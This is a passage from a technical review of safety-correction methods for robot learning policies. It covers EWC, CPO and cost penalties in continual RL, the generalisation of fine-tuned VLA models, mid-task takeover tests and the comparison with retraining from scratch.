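| PPO, reward only | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
| PPO with weight protection | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| Weight protection adjusted for cost | 79% | 0.51 | 126,000 |
| Weight protection and a cost penalty | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |

Weight protection here means elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the usual penalty on changing important weights. It reduced forgetting but not the safety cost. The cost appeared to rise, but it varied so much between training runs that the increase means little. EWC also preserves movements that earned reward while knocking the mug over. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an earlier study from the same university, also found that a policy trained with EWC forgot less than one trained with CPO but violated safety heavily.

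Coursey and colleagues then tried to protect only the safe part of the old behaviour. They divided each recorded step's contribution to a weight's importance by 1 plus the step's cost. A step with the mug lying flat has a cost of 90, so it counts 1/91 as much as a safe one, and training can change the weights behind it almost freely. This didn't reliably make the arm or the runner safer, because nothing in the reward favours safer changes. The adjustment was also weak for the runner, since breaking the speed limit has a cost of 1, which only halves the step's contribution.

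Subtracting five times the cost from the reward cut the runner's total cost from about 6,400 to 390 and its reward by a fifth. The arm also became much safer, but its success rate fell from 88% to 14%. The same factor is far harsher for the arm, which loses 450 points of reward for every step that the mug lies flat, while the runner loses at most 5 per step. Coursey and colleagues tried no other factor, so a milder penalty might have kept more of the skill.

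The arm's low forgetting score under the penalty is also weak evidence that it kept its skills, because a policy that succeeds 14% of the time has little performance to lose. Another tested algorithm had the lowest cost of all but succeeded in only 1% of runs. Forgetting scores therefore need the same check for inaction as safety rates.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to the runner's training loss instead of its reward. The published results are identical, to the last digit, to those without the penalty. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change how the weights are updated. This is a more likely explanation for the identical results than their suggestion that the penalty was too weak.

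A policy can also forget safe behavior when the safety rule stays the same. The arm had to avoid tipping the mug throughout, but with CPO the cost jumped when the arm moved from the tap task to the button task, and again the second time it reached the button task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should protect safety explicitly, for example by rehearsing safety-critical states.

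### Outside the correction data

Peng and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on tasks that each differed from the training tasks in one respect, with the safety rules unchanged. For π0.5, safe completion fell from 29.8% to 26.5% with reworded instructions, 26.3% with the objects moved, 23.7% with the target object recoloured and 21.8% in a different room. Violations rose from 17.5% of runs to 19.5–21.5%.

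These averages don't show that safe completion in the Jar family fell from 27% to zero when the objects moved. The models also had different weak points. Rewording the instructions, for example, eliminated almost all of SmolVLA's safe completions. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models have learned movements that suit familiar scenes without learning to respond to the safety rule itself.

A correction can also fail in the middle of a familiar task. Liu and colleagues let the original model begin a forbidden task and then handed control to a corrected model. Some corrected models never switched on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but switched it on in every run when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

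On average across three sets of tasks, a version of VLA-Forget completed the forbidden task in 31% of takeovers and caused a drop or fall in 20%. The study's own model completed it in 1.3% and caused no drops or falls. That model had learned to hold still at every stage of the task, whereas an arm corrected only at the beginning hasn't been trained to handle a bottle already in its gripper. The tests used only tasks in which holding still is safe, but a robot with an unstable load may need to put it down.

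None of the objects in these tests posed a new type of danger. An arm that has learned not to topple a cup may not have learned to avoid a hot surface, and a model's score on recoloured cups doesn't show whether it has.

### Comparison with training from scratch

Comparing the corrected policy with a safe policy trained from scratch on the same data would show whether correction preserves more skill than starting again. Neither of Zhang and colleagues' experiments includes this comparison. In the cube task, the competing algorithms succeeded only with a head start from the baseline, and on the four-legged robot, the three competing algorithms couldn't reuse old data.

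For Majd and colleagues' ankle prosthesis, retraining from scratch did almost as well as repair on two of the three rules. But that network was small, so retraining it took little compute.

For a larger policy, the result would depend on whether "the same data" includes the data that trained the original policy. An engineer who already has that policy cares only about the extra data needed to correct it, but a comparison of overall efficiency would have to include the original training data, which is most of the total for a VLA model.
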